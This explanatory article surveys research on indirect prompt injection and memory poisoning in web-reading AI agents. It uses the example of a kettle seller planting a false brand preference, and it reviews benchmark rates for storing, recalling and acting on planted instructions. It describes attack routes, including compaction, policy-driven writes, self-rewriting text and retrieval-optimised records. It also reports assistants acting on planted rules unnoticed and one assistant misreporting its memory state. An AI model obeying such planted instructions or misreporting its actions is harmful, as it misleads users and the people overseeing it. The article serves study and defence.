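# Whether AI agents that learn from web content retain planted instructions permanently

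## What it means for a web-reading agent to learn something permanently

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, such as browsing the web, sending email or running commands. Agents read pages that strangers wrote, and the agents or the companies that run them keep some of that text as notes for later tasks, entries in a search index, saved answers, or material for training the next model. Anyone who can publish a page can therefore try to plant an instruction in an agent. How long the instruction lasts depends mostly on where the text ends up.

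Web-reading agents are a broad class. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), an empirical study of planted instructions on the web, includes browsers that navigate pages by themselves, chatbot search features, and small custom tools that only pull product data from shop listings.

### A false preference on a shopping page

Suppose a shopper asks an assistant to compare electric kettles, and the assistant opens several shops' pages. On one page, the seller has hidden a line asking any assistant that reads it to remember that its user prefers the seller's brand, Alder. The shopper has never expressed such a preference.

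Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. An agent reads content that contains hidden instructions and may follow them as if its user had given them. The shopper's request, the developer's instructions and the seller's page all appear as ordinary language in the model's context window, which is the text it can process at one time. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* attributes the weakness to this mixing, because many applications have no reliable way to keep instructions and data apart.

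An ordinary injection lasts only for one session, meaning one continuous conversation or task. When the session closes, the software clears the context window, including the seller's line. The assistant may have ranked the Alder kettle first that afternoon, but the next session starts with nothing from the page. *Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of injections that outlast a session, states that an agent that keeps nothing starts every session in an identical state. Designers have relied on this reset. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting state, explains that the reset lets a designer argue for safety one episode at a time, by checking the current prompt and tool calls.

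The reset does not undo what the agent has already done, so if the assistant bought the kettle, it will still arrive. If the shopper's next search leads to the same page, the planted line could influence the assistant again, but that would be a new injection and not evidence of whether the first one lasted.

### Weights and memory

For planted text to matter in a later session without a second reading of the page, something must carry it there. Yang and colleagues write an agent's state as a pair,

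S = (θ, M),

where θ stands for the weights, the numbers learned in training that fix how a model behaves, and M stands for memory held outside the model. After session j, an update function F takes the old state and the record of the session, C_j, and produces the state for the next one: S_{j+1} = F(S_j, C_j). In the agents they study, the weights stay fixed, so θ_{j+1} = θ_j, and all the learning happens in memory:

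M_{j+1} = F_M(M_j, C_j).

C_j contains everything the agent read during the session, including the seller's line, but only what F_M keeps will last. In *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of memory designs, Du (2026) stresses that a well-designed update doesn't just append text, but also summarises, merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and sometimes deletes. The seller's line may therefore enter memory in other words, or not at all.

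Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026), a post by a company working on AI memory, describes text memory (notes, wikis, files of skills) as the main way today's agents accumulate knowledge. Letta, another company in the field, gave two reasons in December 2025 for not changing a model's weights after release. Training requires careful data selection and human oversight, which developers can't repeat every time an agent learns something new. A developer with millions of users would also have to train a separate model for each user or mix everyone's private experience into shared weights. Du adds that information stored in weights is hard to inspect or delete.

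Most developers choose to keep a model's weights fixed, but they can choose otherwise. Cursor, which makes programming tools, updates the weights of its coding model Composer based on real use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours that collects billions of tokens from user interactions, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights, tests the result and releases it.

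An agent can keep text from the web in several places. One is its memory store, which holds text that it saves in one session and reads back in later ones. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of delayed attacks through memory, notes that commercial assistants increasingly keep such stores. Researchers call it memory poisoning when false or hostile content gets into one. In the example, the assistant saves a note that the shopper prefers Alder.

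The page can also last without the assistant saving anything. A search service may copy it into an index, and retrieval (selecting stored text and placing it in the context window) can then bring it up for any user who asks about kettles. Or, after the assistant recommends Alder once, a semantic cache, which stores past answers, can return the same recommendation to the next person who asks a similar enough question. In *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, a study of injections that cross sessions, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) count retrieval stores, workspace files and the databases behind an agent's tools as persistent state, alongside its memories. Under that broad definition, M also includes indexes and caches.

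The remaining place is θ, the model's weights. A developer may train on the page itself or on conversations in which an agent read it. Memory can also feed into training. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that, for personal accounts, the company may use chats and remembered information to improve its models when a particular setting is on. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) proposes that agents first test experience in external storage and that only repeatedly verified patterns move into the weights. This check matters because a note usually affects one user or team, while a change to shared weights affects everyone who uses the model.

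### Four degrees of persistence

Persistence, in this context, means continued effect after the original planted content has left the context window. In the kettle example its degrees, starting from the ordinary injection, look like this:

| How long the effect lasts | Where the false preference sits | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| For the rest of one session | In the working text of the conversation | The session closes |
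| Across sessions, while the entry exists | In a note the assistant saved | Someone deletes the note, or newer material displaces it |
| Until the entry and every copy are gone | In the note, and also in a summary, a file or a cached answer | Someone finds and deletes every copy |
| Across retrained or successor models | In a later model's weights, or in notes that the later model inherits | Deletion, for inherited notes; for weights, further training or withdrawal of the model |

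Leftover copies make deletion difficult even in everyday use. OpenAI tells users that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it, and that fully removing remembered information means checking the memory summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, library files and connected apps. The company may also keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging, though these logs need not influence any answer. Ding and colleagues find the same problem across research systems, where deletion typically edits one representation of a record but leaves earlier summaries intact. If a shopper deletes the Alder note, her assistant's summary of her tastes may still include Alder.

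An agent's saved memory can outlast its model's weights. When a company replaces the model behind an assistant, it can give the old notes to the new model, which can read them because they are text. Letta expected in June 2026 that the most valuable agents would carry their memory across model generations, though it builds memory software and has an interest in that forecast. A preference in the old model's weights disappears with that model unless the successor is built from the same weights or trains on the same material.

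A planted instruction is permanent, strictly speaking, only if it reaches the last degree, where it keeps its effect when the model changes, and if nobody has a working way to remove it. A note passed on to a new model meets the first condition, but the shopper can quickly delete it if she knows it is there. She has no comparable way to remove an instruction from the model's weights because, as Ding and colleagues put it, nobody can delete a fact from a weight matrix the way one drops a row from a database. A note that lasts for years because no one looks at it is persistent rather than permanent, though it may still harm the person it misleads.

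### Stored, recalled, acted on

A planted line that has reached memory has not yet done anything. A later session must bring it back into the context window, and the model must then act on it. For one later session,

P(lasting effect) = P(stored) × P(recalled, given stored) × P(acted on, given recalled).

Xie and colleagues measure the same links by counting. Of N attempts, N_W end with the agent saving the content. N_I of those saved items reappear in a later session, and N_A of those that reappear produce the behaviour the attacker wanted. The success rates for the links are N_W/N, N_I/N_W and N_A/N_I, and their product is N_A/N, the share of all attempts that worked.

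Each link has its own denominator, so a high rate for one of them can mislead. If an agent saves 90% of planted lines, recalls half of what it saved and acts on 40% of what it recalls, a headline could truthfully report 90%, but the chance of an effect in a given later session is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 18%. In the shopping trials that Xie and colleagues ran, Llama-3.1-8B saved 96% of the planted content and GLM-5.1 saved 37%, yet Llama's overall rate was lower, at 28% compared with 35%. Nor can the first link's rate from one study be multiplied by the last link's rate from another, because the later rates describe only the cases that passed the earlier steps in that particular agent.

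Recall depends heavily on the kind of storage. Some systems load certain memory files into every session by default, so recall of text in those files is close to certain. In other systems, the agent sees an entry only if it runs a search that finds it, so a note about kettles may go unread for months while the agent books travel.

The formula covers one later session, and a stored entry may get many. If each session gave an independent chance, the probability of at least one effect in n sessions would be

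P(stored) × [1 − (1 − r × a)^n],

with r for the recall rate and a for the rate of acting on what is recalled. With the invented figures above, 18% for one session grows to about 80% over ten. Independence is generous to the attacker, since a model that ignored the note on Monday will probably ignore it on Tuesday. Still, a low rate per session is weak comfort when the entry stays for a year.

The chain doesn't fully measure danger from the web, because it begins once the agent has met the planted content and leaves out how often that happens. Xie and colleagues begin their trials with a hostile request sent directly to the agent, so their storage rates are an uncertain guide to what happens when an assistant merely browses. When applied to a model's weights, "stored" means that training changed the model's behaviour, and "recalled" means that a later prompt brings the behaviour out.

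### Facts, instructions and preferences

The seller could instead have planted a false claim, such as that Alder kettles break down less often than others. An assistant can weigh that claim against other evidence, and one honest product test may show that it is false. Product tests are irrelevant to an instruction to recommend Alder, so the assistant would have to ask who gave the instruction and whether that person had any right to.

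A note that the shopper prefers Alder resembles both a factual claim and an instruction. It is worded as a statement about her, and the statement is false. But Ding and colleagues distinguish plain facts, which an agent reasons over as evidence, from preferences, which it applies as standing instructions. The assistant may therefore follow the note every time she shops, even though it contains no command.

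Storage can make a planted instruction harder to recognise. Xie and colleagues point out that the system may summarise or transform text when saving it, so a command on the seller's page can become a mild remark about the user, which a filter that looks for commands would miss. Ding and colleagues describe memories kept as plain text in which the source of each statement is lost, after which the agent credits it to the wrong party. The agent then can't tell the seller's words from the shopper's own, and it would have to ask her, because kettle reviews can't show who said what.

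A planted preference is still less powerful than a direct order from the user. In the trials by Xie and colleagues, false facts took effect far more often than planted preferences, which had to displace criteria the agent already held. But preferences can come to cover more than anyone intended, even without an attacker. In an example from Ding and colleagues, a preference for fast checkout builds up over many ordinary conversations until the agent treats it as permission to buy without asking for confirmation.

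## How a planted instruction enters memory and is acted on later

In the kettle example, the assistant saved a note because the seller's page contained an instruction to do so. Agents also write to memory without being instructed to, so a planted line can be saved even if it doesn't include such a request. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four write channels by what triggers the write and by who or what decides its content.

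### Four ways into memory

In an explicit write, the agent reads an instruction to remember something and stores the content as given. Users rely on this when they ask an assistant to remember an allergy or a deadline. But the model can mistake a request planted in a seller's web page for one from the user.

A policy-driven write can happen without such a request. The system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, often includes a rule to save whatever seems useful or relevant, and the agent judges incoming text against that rule. If Alder's page merely describes its reader as a loyal Alder customer, an assistant with a vague rule may save that as a helpful fact about the shopper. Dash and colleagues call this a weak-signal attack because the page contains no command for a filter to detect.

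The third channel is compaction. When a long session nears the context window's limit, or when the session closes, the agent's software has the model summarise the history and saves the summary. The software typically prompts the model to include what matters, without requiring it to separate the user's statements from those of strangers. A claim can look important to the model just because it appeared on several of the pages the assistant opened.

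Some agents also save the steps of a finished task as a skill to follow next time. If the assistant began its kettle search at Alder's shop and the purchase went smoothly, it may save a skill for buying kitchen goods that starts at that shop. HERMES, an open-source agent from Nous Research, keeps revising its skills as it uses them and counts every step that ran without an error as validated. Dash and colleagues infer that repetition would further entrench a planted step, though they tested only one follow-up session.

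In every channel except the explicit write, the model's own judgement determines what goes into memory.

### Agents that save and recall freely

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attack cases, to measure how well these routes work. In each case, an agent gets an ordinary task, such as handling email, reading files or browsing, and the material contains a planted instruction. When the session ends, a second language model, the judge, checks the memory store for that instruction or a paraphrase of it. A new session then opens with a request on a related subject, and the judge decides whether the agent's response reflects the planted instruction.

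The researchers ran the cases on HERMES and on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. Both agents used the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, and kept their default memory settings. The results in per cent were:

| Route into memory | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: acted on, if stored | HERMES: stored | HERMES: acted on, if stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit write, immediate command | 18.3 | 44.2 | 42.7 | 86.3 |
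| Explicit write, command that waits for the user's reply | 67.9 | 13.8 | 76.0 | 92.8 |
| Policy-driven write, false fact | 8.3 | 5.9 | 64.5 | 42.1 |
| Policy-driven write, false record of a past task | 31.7 | 11.7 | 73.3 | 35.5 |
| Compaction | 45.1 | 11.3 | 85.2 | 69.9 |
| Experience into procedure | not supported | – | 58.3 | 61.7 |
| Average | 34.3 | 17.4 | 66.7 | 64.7 |

The "acted on" columns measure recall and action together, so an agent that did nothing may have failed to recall the entry or may have recalled it and ignored it. Multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack, then averaging the results, shows that the response in the later session changed in about 5% of all cases for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

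Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to the design of the two agents. HERMES has a more permissive rule about what to save, and it compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters, which adversarial text easily reaches. It also copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, so stored entries are always in context. They describe OpenClaw as recalling an entry only when the agent decides to run a memory search. The permissive rule roughly doubles the storage rate in HERMES, and the difference in the later steps is nearly fourfold.

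Dash and colleagues conclude that agents which write and retrieve memory more freely are proportionally easier to poison. A comparison of two agents can show that the risk rises with freer memory use, but it is hardly enough to show that the risk rises in proportion. The same habits also help an agent carry knowledge through a long project.

MPBench is weaker evidence about the open web than its list of tasks suggests, because in the browsing, email and chat tasks the agent doesn't fetch the hostile page itself. The benchmark places the planted text beside the user's request, in a block labelled as external data with an instruction to treat it as untrusted. The warning could make an agent less likely to follow the planted text than if it had opened the page itself. Results might also differ if the two agents ran on another model.

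### How often six models stored planted text

*Hidden in Memory* reports separate rates for storage, recall and use in six models that were current in May 2026. The attacker controls one document that the user gives to the assistant, but cannot access the memory store or later conversations. The researchers made 700 pairs, each matching a document with a false memory for the assistant to save. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, court cases, patents, code and web pages. About a tenth came from the study's two collections of HTML pages, so most of the evidence concerns the kind of file a user might upload.

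In 500 of the pairs, the attacker wanted to change how the assistant talks to its user. The false memory might be a liking for a brand, a political opinion, or an illness or debt that the user doesn't have. In the other 200, the attacker wanted to change what an agent does, for example by making it copy files to an outsider or loosen a security threshold. A judge model counted an attack as successful only if the saved memory kept the attacker's meaning.

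The study covers two ways of writing to memory. In the first, the model selects what to save and calls a memory tool. In the second, a separate manager model later reads the user's question and the assistant's reply and selects what to keep. The manager is not given the document, so planted text reaches it only if the assistant repeats that text in its reply.

The main attack is a single reusable text that the researchers had refined beforehand by automated search on other models. For comparison, they ran a cruder attack from earlier work, which disguises the false memory as part of a customer review. The storage rates in per cent were:

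| Model | Behaviour goals, model writes | Behaviour goals, manager writes | Agent-action goals, model writes | Agent-action goals, manager writes | Crude attack: behaviour goals, model writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 80.4 | 97.0 | 61.5 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 75.0 | 91.5 | 46.5 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 13.6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 54.2 | 67.0 | 59.0 | 62.4 |
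| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 78.8 | 81.0 | 65.0 | 62.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 86.4 | 88.5 | 82.5 | 79.0 |

(An appendix gives DeepSeek 82.2% in the first column, without explaining the difference.)

The last column matters for judging what an ordinary hostile page could do. GPT-5.5 stored the crude attack 4.2% of the time and the refined one 99.8% of the time, so its high figure reflects what a skilled attacker could achieve. Gemini, Kimi and DeepSeek stored even the crude version in more than 60% of cases. Wording alone can account for most of the gap between crude and refined attacks. In a smaller test with 30 pairs, GPT-5.4's average storage rate ranged from 2.5% to 97.5% depending on the style the researchers used to phrase the same request.

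Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved false preferences much more often than instructions for later action. When it saved nothing, it told the user that the document contained a suspicious request 42% of the time for behaviour goals and 61% of the time for agent-action goals. GPT-5.5 almost always answered the question without mentioning the planted text. Silence protects the memory store equally well, but it leaves the user unaware that the document is hostile, so they may open it again with a different assistant.

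Rates fell in every row when a manager model wrote to memory. In that setup two models have to fail, because the assistant must mention the planted claim and the manager must then choose to keep it.

### What the surrounding software changes

The main tests used one manager, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which was the most permissive of the five compared. Given the same conversations from all six assistants, it stored the false memory in 63.8% of cases, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stored it in 24.3%. The rates in the table's manager columns are therefore towards the high end for this arrangement. Cautious managers often wrote nothing in borderline cases, and some recorded the document's topic but not the false preference.

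The researchers also swapped the software surrounding the models in three of the assistants. Each company's software has its own system prompt and memory tool, and differs in where it places stored memories in the model's input and how it presents an uploaded file. On a sample of 100 pairs, GPT-5.5 under the same attack stored 97% of the false memories in a setup modelled on ChatGPT, 3% in one modelled on Claude and 1% in one modelled on Gemini.

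By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.6's storage rate rose from 36% in its own setup to 77% in the ChatGPT one. Part of its resistance seems to come from the model itself, because even in the ChatGPT setup it stored only 56% of the agent-action goals, compared with 94% for GPT-5.5. The storage rate therefore depends on both the model and the software around it, and a company could change it substantially by updating the software without changing the model.

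The researchers reconstructed these setups largely from leaked system prompts and by asking the assistants how uploaded files appeared to them, because the companies don't fully publish their prompts. They also shortened Claude's prompt to about a tenth of its length to save money. In a check on 50 pairs, the short version produced 31 successful attacks and the full version 32.

### Recall and use in later sessions

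*Hidden in Memory* tests the later links separately, using 400 of the goals, half of them behaviour goals and half agent-action goals. The researchers placed a false memory among harmless ones, opened a new session without the hostile document, and gave the assistant a task. The task was a conversation of three to six turns for behaviour goals, and office or technical work in a simulated OpenClaw workspace for agent-action goals. Half the tasks were related to the false memory.

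The researchers asked each model directly to save the goals and used its paraphrases as the memories, borrowing another model's version when a model refused. They didn't use the memories the attacks had planted because Claude Sonnet 4.6 had stored so few agent-action goals that its later rates would have rested on a handful of cases. The results show how a model treats a false memory it already holds, including some it would have declined to store.

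A model that selects relevant memories recalled the false one for 90–98% of related requests, but only 3–18% of unrelated ones. The Alder note will very probably come up when the shopper asks about toasters, but probably not when she asks for help with a letter to her landlord.

This selectivity depends on the recall method. The researchers also tried semantic search, which ranks memories by how close their meaning is to the request and always returns a fixed number. When it returned five memories from a store of 40 to 60, false behaviour memories appeared for 3–6% of unrelated conversations; when it returned 15, the figure was 34–44%. False agent-action memories appeared for 98–99% of unrelated tasks at either setting. The researchers attribute this to the fact that a planted rule about handling files resembles almost any request to an agent that handles files. According to the study, ChatGPT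 puts every memory in the context window.

The next table gives the percentage of sessions in which a recalled false memory affected the assistant's answer or action.

| Model | Behaviour, related request | Behaviour, unrelated request | Agent action, related request | Agent action, unrelated request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 42 | 0 | 83 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54 | 0 | 79 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69 | 2 | 60 | 6 |
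| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83 | 5 | 89 | 17 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 78 | 5 | 82 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85 | 6 | 80 | 11 |

The range from 60% to 89% in the third column is the study's most prominent result. The introduction calls this a retrieval rate, but the results table shows it is the rate of use after recall. Each cell covers 100 cases, and the margin of error for related requests is about 6 to 10 percentage points either way.

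When a planted memory is relevant to the task, the model is more likely to use it as well as recall it. *Hidden in Memory* attributes this to how the memory blends into the task. A good assistant should take preferences and house rules into account, so the model can follow a planted one while appearing to do what the user asked. Models often treated an invented health condition or money problem as a real constraint and rebuilt their advice around it.

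Which model looks safest depends on the task. GPT-5.4 was the least affected by false memories in conversation, but it acted on more of the related agent-action memories than any model except Gemini. Attempts to leak data were among the hardest memories to plant, but once they were stored, every model acted on them more often than on any other kind, at rates from 44% to 67% across related and unrelated tasks combined. A low rate of storing dangerous instructions therefore doesn't show that a model will rarely act on those it does store.

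### Multiplying the rates

The three links can now be put together for one case. GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of behaviour goals when it wrote its own memory, recalled 92% of false memories for related requests, and used 54% of those it recalled. The chance that one planted document affects one later, related conversation is then

0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54 ≈ 0.50.

The last link does most of the limiting here.

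Multiplying in this way assumes that planted memories behave like the paraphrases that stood in for them. *Hidden in Memory* checks this assumption for five of the models (all but DeepSeek) by carrying the memories that an attack had actually produced into the later session. GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in all 100 related behaviour cases, the selecting model recalled 95 of them, and 58 affected the conversation, giving a linked rate of 58%. With every memory in the context window, the linked rate was 54%. Both rates are somewhat above the product, but the margin of error on the use rate alone could account for the difference.

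With a selecting model, the other models' linked rates ranged from 41% (GPT-5.4) to 74% (Gemini) for related behaviour requests, and from 3% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 66% (Kimi) for related agent tasks. Claude stored only three memories in 100 attempts but later recalled and acted on all three, so its rate of use among stored memories was 100%.

For unrelated requests, the linked rates with a selecting model were at most 1% in conversation and 5% in agent work. The researchers estimated a much higher rate, 27.5%, for Gemini on unrelated agent tasks under semantic search. That estimate uses the rate of use from the selecting-model runs, where Gemini acted on about five of only twelve recalled memories. When the researchers put every memory in Gemini's context window and measured the outcome directly, the linked rate was 7%, so the estimate is probably too high.

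Low rates can add up when an agent does many tasks. With all memories in view, GPT-5.4 stored 79% of the planted instructions in the unrelated agent cases and acted on 13.9% of those it stored, so the chance that it would store a planted instruction and act on it in a single task was about 11%. Over ten tasks, the earlier formula for repeated sessions, which assumes independence, gives a chance of 0.79 × (1 − 0.861^10), or about 61%, that it would act on the instruction at least once.

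### Tests on live assistants

The researchers also tried some attacks by hand on the public websites of four assistants, to check whether their reconstructed setups had given accurate results. They used 25 documents per assistant and chose only attacks that had already worked in the laboratory. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, Kimi K2.6 in 22 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16. The Gemini result appears only in an appendix to the paper.

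Because of how the researchers chose the documents, these counts measure transfer from the laboratory to the real product. Claude stored all six agent-action memories in the website test, although it had initially accepted only 6.5% of such attacks. So the risk to a Claude user from a document like these in the spring of 2026 was far below 96%. The test does establish that the weakness existed in products on sale.

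Gemini's lower count partly reflects errors about its own memory. In several runs it responded that it couldn't form memories, although the feature was on. In others it reported saving something, but the researchers found no such entry. The website tests ended once a memory was stored, so they didn't measure how often the live products later acted on the false memories.

### Redirected decisions in otherwise normal work

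A planted rule can take effect without making the agent's work look odd or incomplete, so the user may not notice it. In one example from *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an expense record names a travel company as the party to reimburse. An imported note contains an instruction to use a different company in future summaries, and the agent saves this as a rule. Later, when the note is gone and the user asks for a routine summary, the agent produces a complete, tidy document that names the wrong company.

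The benchmark has 288 such cases, made by combining 24 attack templates with 12 settings, such as email, finance, health and software maintenance. In 192 cases the planted instruction sits in outside content, as in indirect prompt injection, and in the other 96 it comes as a direct message from a colleague with little authority. The attack may harm the user, the owner of a workspace or someone outside the workspace. Wang and colleagues ran all the cases three times on four configurations, pairing OpenClaw and the programming agent Claude Code each with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

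Each run starts with a session in which the agent encounters the planted instruction. If the agent stores the instruction, the researchers remove the hostile content and open a new session with an ordinary task that mentions neither the instruction nor the attacker's preferred choice. A judge model then assesses whether the agent made the attacker's choice, whether it completed the task, and whether it behaved strangely, such as by looping or contradicting itself.

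When the instructions came from outside content, the rules that agents retained redirected between 59% and 76% of later decisions. The agents failed some part of the legitimate task in 12–18% of these sessions and behaved oddly in 3–8%. Averaged over the four configurations, agents made a redirected decision, completed the task and showed no visible anomaly in 55.7% of the sessions. Someone who checked only for unfinished work and odd behavior would not have caught the redirection in those sessions.

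The agent software again mattered more than the model. Switching between GPT-5 and Gemini changed the rate of redirected decisions by 1 to 3 percentage points, while switching between OpenClaw and Claude Code changed it by 12 to 17 points.

The agents retained between 75% and 92% of the rules planted in outside content, but two features of the experiment's design raise these rates. The task in the first session explicitly asks the agent to adopt a workflow convention, so saving a rule is part of the job, whereas a shopper who asks for a comparison of kettles makes no such request. An agent that fails to save the rule also gets one follow-up prompt.

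The rates from 59% to 76% also exclude runs in which the agent retained nothing. OpenClaw with GPT-5, for example, retained the rule in 480 of 576 runs and made the attacker's choice in 360 of those 480. That is a rate of 75% when the rule was retained, but 62.5% across all runs. The other three configurations have rates between 49% and 57% across all runs, calculated from the study's counts.

In Wang and colleagues' main runs, Claude Code kept other saved state as well as its memory files, so they caution against attributing the whole effect to memory. The outcomes they measured were choices in documents about invented companies, and no money or data was transferred.

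Counting all runs, OpenClaw made the attacker's choice in 57–62% of Wang and colleagues' trials with planted outside content, but it followed the planted instruction in only about 5% of cases in Dash and colleagues' MPBench. The two studies used different models and software versions, and Wang and colleagues' task invited the agent to adopt a rule. OpenClaw also had to search its memory in MPBench, whereas Wang and colleagues copied selected memory files into a fresh workspace and switched memory search off. A vulnerability rate for OpenClaw is hard to interpret without these details.

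### A seller's image

Wang and colleagues also ran smaller experiments in which the agent saw the planted content once, got no follow-up prompt, and carried only its own memory files into the next session. In one, which closely resembles the kettle example, Claude Code running Claude Haiku 5.5 had to rank three options by the scores on a web page. A seller's image on the page contained a request to remember to put that seller first in future, although its product had the lowest score. In a new session without the page, the agent ranked that seller first in 40% of 240 cases, compared with 2.5% when the earlier page had a clean image. The rate was 42.5% when the researchers supplied the same words as text rather than in an image.

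The agent stored planted instructions much less reliably here than in the main study. It retained the seller's rule from 52.5% of the images and 60% of the texts. In six image cases and six text cases, it favoured the seller even though the judge had found no complete rule in its memory. The check may have missed a partial entry, or the planted content may have influenced the agent in some other way.

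Relevance also affected storage. In a separate experiment with GPT-5, the researchers varied how well the promoted product fitted the category the user had asked about. When it fitted well, OpenClaw stored the seller's rule in 60% of cases and Claude Code in 50%. When it fitted poorly, the rates fell to 30% and 25%. An agent would therefore be more likely to store Alder's line from a page about kettles than from one about garden furniture.

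Among the three studies' findings, these single-exposure results come closest to showing a stranger's page influencing a later purchase, but they don't reproduce live browsing. The image test used static images in a sandbox and one combination of agent and model, and the later session followed with no unrelated work in between.

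## How long a planted instruction lasts in memory

In most of the experiments described so far, the later session began soon after the instruction was planted, with little or no other work in between. A real shopper may not ask about kitchen goods again for months, and by then her assistant will have saved hundreds of other things. Whether the Alder note still affects the assistant depends on what the memory system has done with it and how much other material now competes with it.

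Notes in an agent's memory usually don't expire with age. In the most common design, the agent searches a database for entries with similar meaning. *Continuum Memory Architectures for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes this design as static storage, where items never decay and looking them up changes nothing. An entry in such a system stops being used only as a side effect of something else.

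### What removes a planted entry

Some agents keep only their most recent text, up to a fixed length L, and discard the oldest when they run out of room:

M_{j+1} = Truncate(M_j ⊕ C_j, L),

where ⊕ means that the record of the new session goes on the end. The Alder note leaves such a memory once newer sessions have filled the space. Yang and colleagues tested this in *Zombie Agents* with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash. Each agent met hostile web content during three rounds of browsing and then worked through 20 rounds of unrelated web tasks. Four kinds of ordinary injection all vanished from memory as the window filled.

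Summarising can also remove planted text. In the same study, agents that stored their sessions as raw history carried out the attacker's command in about 77% of later rounds. The rate was about 12% for agents that stored written reflections on each session, and between 3% and 15% for those that stored refined lessons from experience. The researchers don't count this as a defence, because a command that gets through the rewriting can end up in memory, where the agent treats it as a rule it has learned.

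A summary may also lose the planted wording but keep its influence. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran 200 pairs of conversations among several agents. The conversations in each pair differed only in whether one agent was hostile or constructive. Summaries of the hostile conversations scored below the usual threshold on an automatic toxicity detector, but agents that read them still wrote more toxic replies than agents that read the matching neutral summaries. This experiment concerned tone, so it is only indirect evidence about planted commands.

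With competition, the entry stays in the store, but other entries take its place in the search results. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InjecMEM*, planted a single record on a chosen subject in a system called MemoryOS, kept adding harmless conversations, and asked about 50 questions on the subject. When the record relied on an ordinary paragraph about the subject, the system recalled it for 52–72% of first questions, depending on the subject, but for only 6–11% of the first 50 questions overall. The second figure includes the early questions, so recall near the end was probably lower. The researchers attribute the decline to the growing number of conversations on the same subject. Each question the shopper asks about kettles leaves a record that competes with the Alder note the next time she asks.

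Planted records last longer when they are written to turn up in searches. Those that Tian and colleagues designed for wide recall were still retrieved for 30–47% of the 50 questions. *MemMorph* (2026) also reports that cruder planted records gradually dropped out of the search results as a store grew from 300 harmless records to 2,000, while three optimised ones still redirected the agent in 43.1% of trials.

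A crowded-out entry remains in the store. The agent may retrieve it again if the shopper asks a question that is closer to it than to any other entry, or if the developer raises the number of memories the agent retrieves.

### What renews it

Some developers do make memories fade, but the rules they use can favour whatever the agent recalls most. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes one in which an entry's weight falls with the time t since the system last retrieved it successfully. The curve is a Weibull function, usually written

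w = exp(−(t/η)^κ),

where η sets how fast the weight falls and κ sets the shape of the curve. Suppose η is 30 days and κ is 1. A note that nobody recalls for 90 days has a weight of about 0.05, so the system may well discard it. If the assistant recalls the note every ten days, its weight never drops below 0.72. Such a rule clears out planted notes that were doing nothing and keeps the ones that have been influencing the agent.

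An agent that acts on a planted note may save a record of what it did that includes the instruction, and this copying renews the planted text more thoroughly. In *Zombie Agents*, text designed to get itself rewritten into memory remained in the fixed window for all 20-odd rounds tested, while ordinary injections disappeared. The test ran well past the length of the window, but a personal assistant would be in use for much longer.

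The results for searchable memory in *Zombie Agents* depend on very heavy exposure. The researchers used a database of 3,000 entries, and the agent worked through 300 rounds of tasks designed to lead it to the hostile content. By the end, the memory held roughly 240 planted copies, compared with about 100 for ordinary injections, and a search that returned 50 entries included about 23 planted copies. An assistant that opens one seller's page once would start with at most one copy. The paper also describes a medical assistant and a shopping assistant that were compromised by a single exposure, but it presents them as case studies and gives no success rates.

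False entries can spread through an agent's memory by copying, even without an attacker. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied agents that answer questions from a memory and write their answers back into it, without deleting anything. The share of false entries rises when the chance that the next entry is false exceeds the current share, and falls when that chance is lower. Runs therefore tended to end with the memory either mostly clean or mostly false. Of 220 runs that began with 90% false entries, only 3.6% ended between these two outcomes, compared with the 20.6% expected from an even spread. A threshold based on how readily a model copies false records predicted the direction in 353 of 360 runs that used real facts.

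Almost none of these runs were close to their average, so a moderate average rate in a study of planted text may also combine runs where nothing happened with runs where the text took over. But these memory stores started with at least 10% false entries, and the agents drew records at random. When Chen and colleagues ranked records by similarity of meaning instead, the share of runs in which false entries took over changed by 50 percentage points.

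An agent that rereads a planted instruction can appear to have remembered it. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), a stored rule survived two harmless sessions and was still available in the fourth. But the agent could still access the hostile document, and in 1,480 of the 2,520 attack runs it searched that document collection again during a harmless session. Those runs can't show how long the instruction would have stayed in memory from the first reading alone.

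### Following one poisoned result through many tasks

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) avoid that problem by planting text once and tracing it through everything the agent does afterwards. They append the text to a single tool result, the output an agent gets when it opens a file, reads a message or queries a service. In most runs they do this during the first task. Each later task runs in a new session, so the planted text can reach it only through memory.

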